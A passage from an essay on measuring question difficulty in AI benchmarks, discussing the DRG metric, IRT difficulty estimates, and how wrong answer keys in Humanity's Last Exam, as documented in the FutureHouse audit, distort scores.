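The DRG formula measures how much reasoning changed the results. It doesn't show whether a model's mistakes fall on questions that people find hard or easy, although Park and colleagues present it as a way to tell. The next table gives invented figures for two models. Each percentage is the share of questions on which the model does worse than people.

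| Model | Hard, without reasoning | Hard, with reasoning | Easy, without reasoning | Easy, with reasoning | DRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 60% | 5% | +25 |
| Second | 70% | 10% | 70% | 5% | −5 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 do worse than people equally often in both groups, yet their DRG values differ by 30 points. The results therefore show that reasoning helped the two models on different questions, not that only one of them now fails where people fail.

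In a simpler and more informative analysis in the same paper, Park and colleagues plotted each model's error rate against people's and measured the slope. A slope of 1 means that the model's errors increase with difficulty as fast as people's do. Reasoning raised the slope from 0.44 to 0.88 for a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, so its failures resembled people's more closely. For GPT-5.1, reasoning lowered the slope from 0.74 to 0.14, because the model solved most of the hard questions too. The best models make few errors to compare. Gemini 3 Pro's 99.4% accuracy means it got about two of the 339 questions wrong.

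On individual questions, the two kinds of difficulty can diverge in either direction. When it had to answer immediately, Qwen3-VL-32B solved none of the 23 questions that at least 93% of people got wrong, but it solved nine when it could reason first. On a question that only 38% of people got wrong, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, without extended reasoning, but when it reasoned at length, it got the question wrong in all five attempts, answering 4√13 or 16.

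Other studies also report different results on how closely human and model difficulty match. Kordi and colleagues' IRT estimates barely correlated with most human measures, but Sun and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Easy2Hard-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that also estimates difficulty with IRT. When people judged which of two questions was harder, the benchmark's IRT estimates matched their answers better than GPT-4's difficulty ratings did. These findings are compatible, since the estimates could beat GPT-4's ratings and still agree with people only moderately.

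### Wrong answer keys look like hard questions

A failure rate counts disagreements with the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as failing, and IRT gives the question a high difficulty. Human error rates have the same problem. Wrong keys are much less of a concern for Sudoku or zebra puzzles, because a solver can find the answer and check that it is the only one.

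If benchmark makers keep only the questions that models fail, a larger share of the questions will have wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong key. A model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and never gives the answer listed in a wrong key. It is marked wrong on 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%. A better model that answers 95% of the 950 correctly misses only about 48 of them, so more than half of the selected questions have a wrong key.

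*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions. The organisers tested every submission on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Over 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, which reviewers with graduate degrees then examined in two rounds. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

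The first scores were low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this is "partially by design", because they had removed the questions that existing models could answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how far those models were behind experts in general.

### An audit of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it published an audit that combined expert review with AI analysis. It estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in these subjects.

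FutureHouse blamed the exam's errors on incentives that rewarded questions that models failed. The review process may also have let errors through. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

The exam's organisers responded with their own check, which they added to their paper. They reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object.

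These figures only approximate the share of wrong answer keys, since an expert who disagrees with a key can be mistaken and published studies can conflict. They also don't apply to mathematics, which the exam emphasises. But even 18% is a lot for a benchmark whose abstract describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

How much wrong keys affect scores depends on how good the models are. If 18% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer scores about 82%. The errors hardly matter for a model that scores 8%, because it would still solve only about 10% of the sound questions. They matter a great deal near the 82% ceiling, where two models that score 78% and 81% may differ mainly in how often they happen to agree with a wrong key. A score well above 82% would suggest that a model had learned the errors.

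Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that as models improve, a benchmark depends more on its hardest questions to distinguish between them. Those questions are also the most likely to have wrong answer keys, so expert checking is most valuable there. Questions that every model fails don't affect the current ranking, so little would be lost by leaving them out until someone has checked them.

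The pattern of answers can help reviewers decide which questions to check first. A question deserves attention if weak models get it right more often than strong ones, or if several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The one-parameter model can't detect the first sign, because it uses only the total number of correct answers. Strong models can share a misconception, so neither sign proves that the key is wrong, and an expert still has to decide. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that it vetted after the audit.
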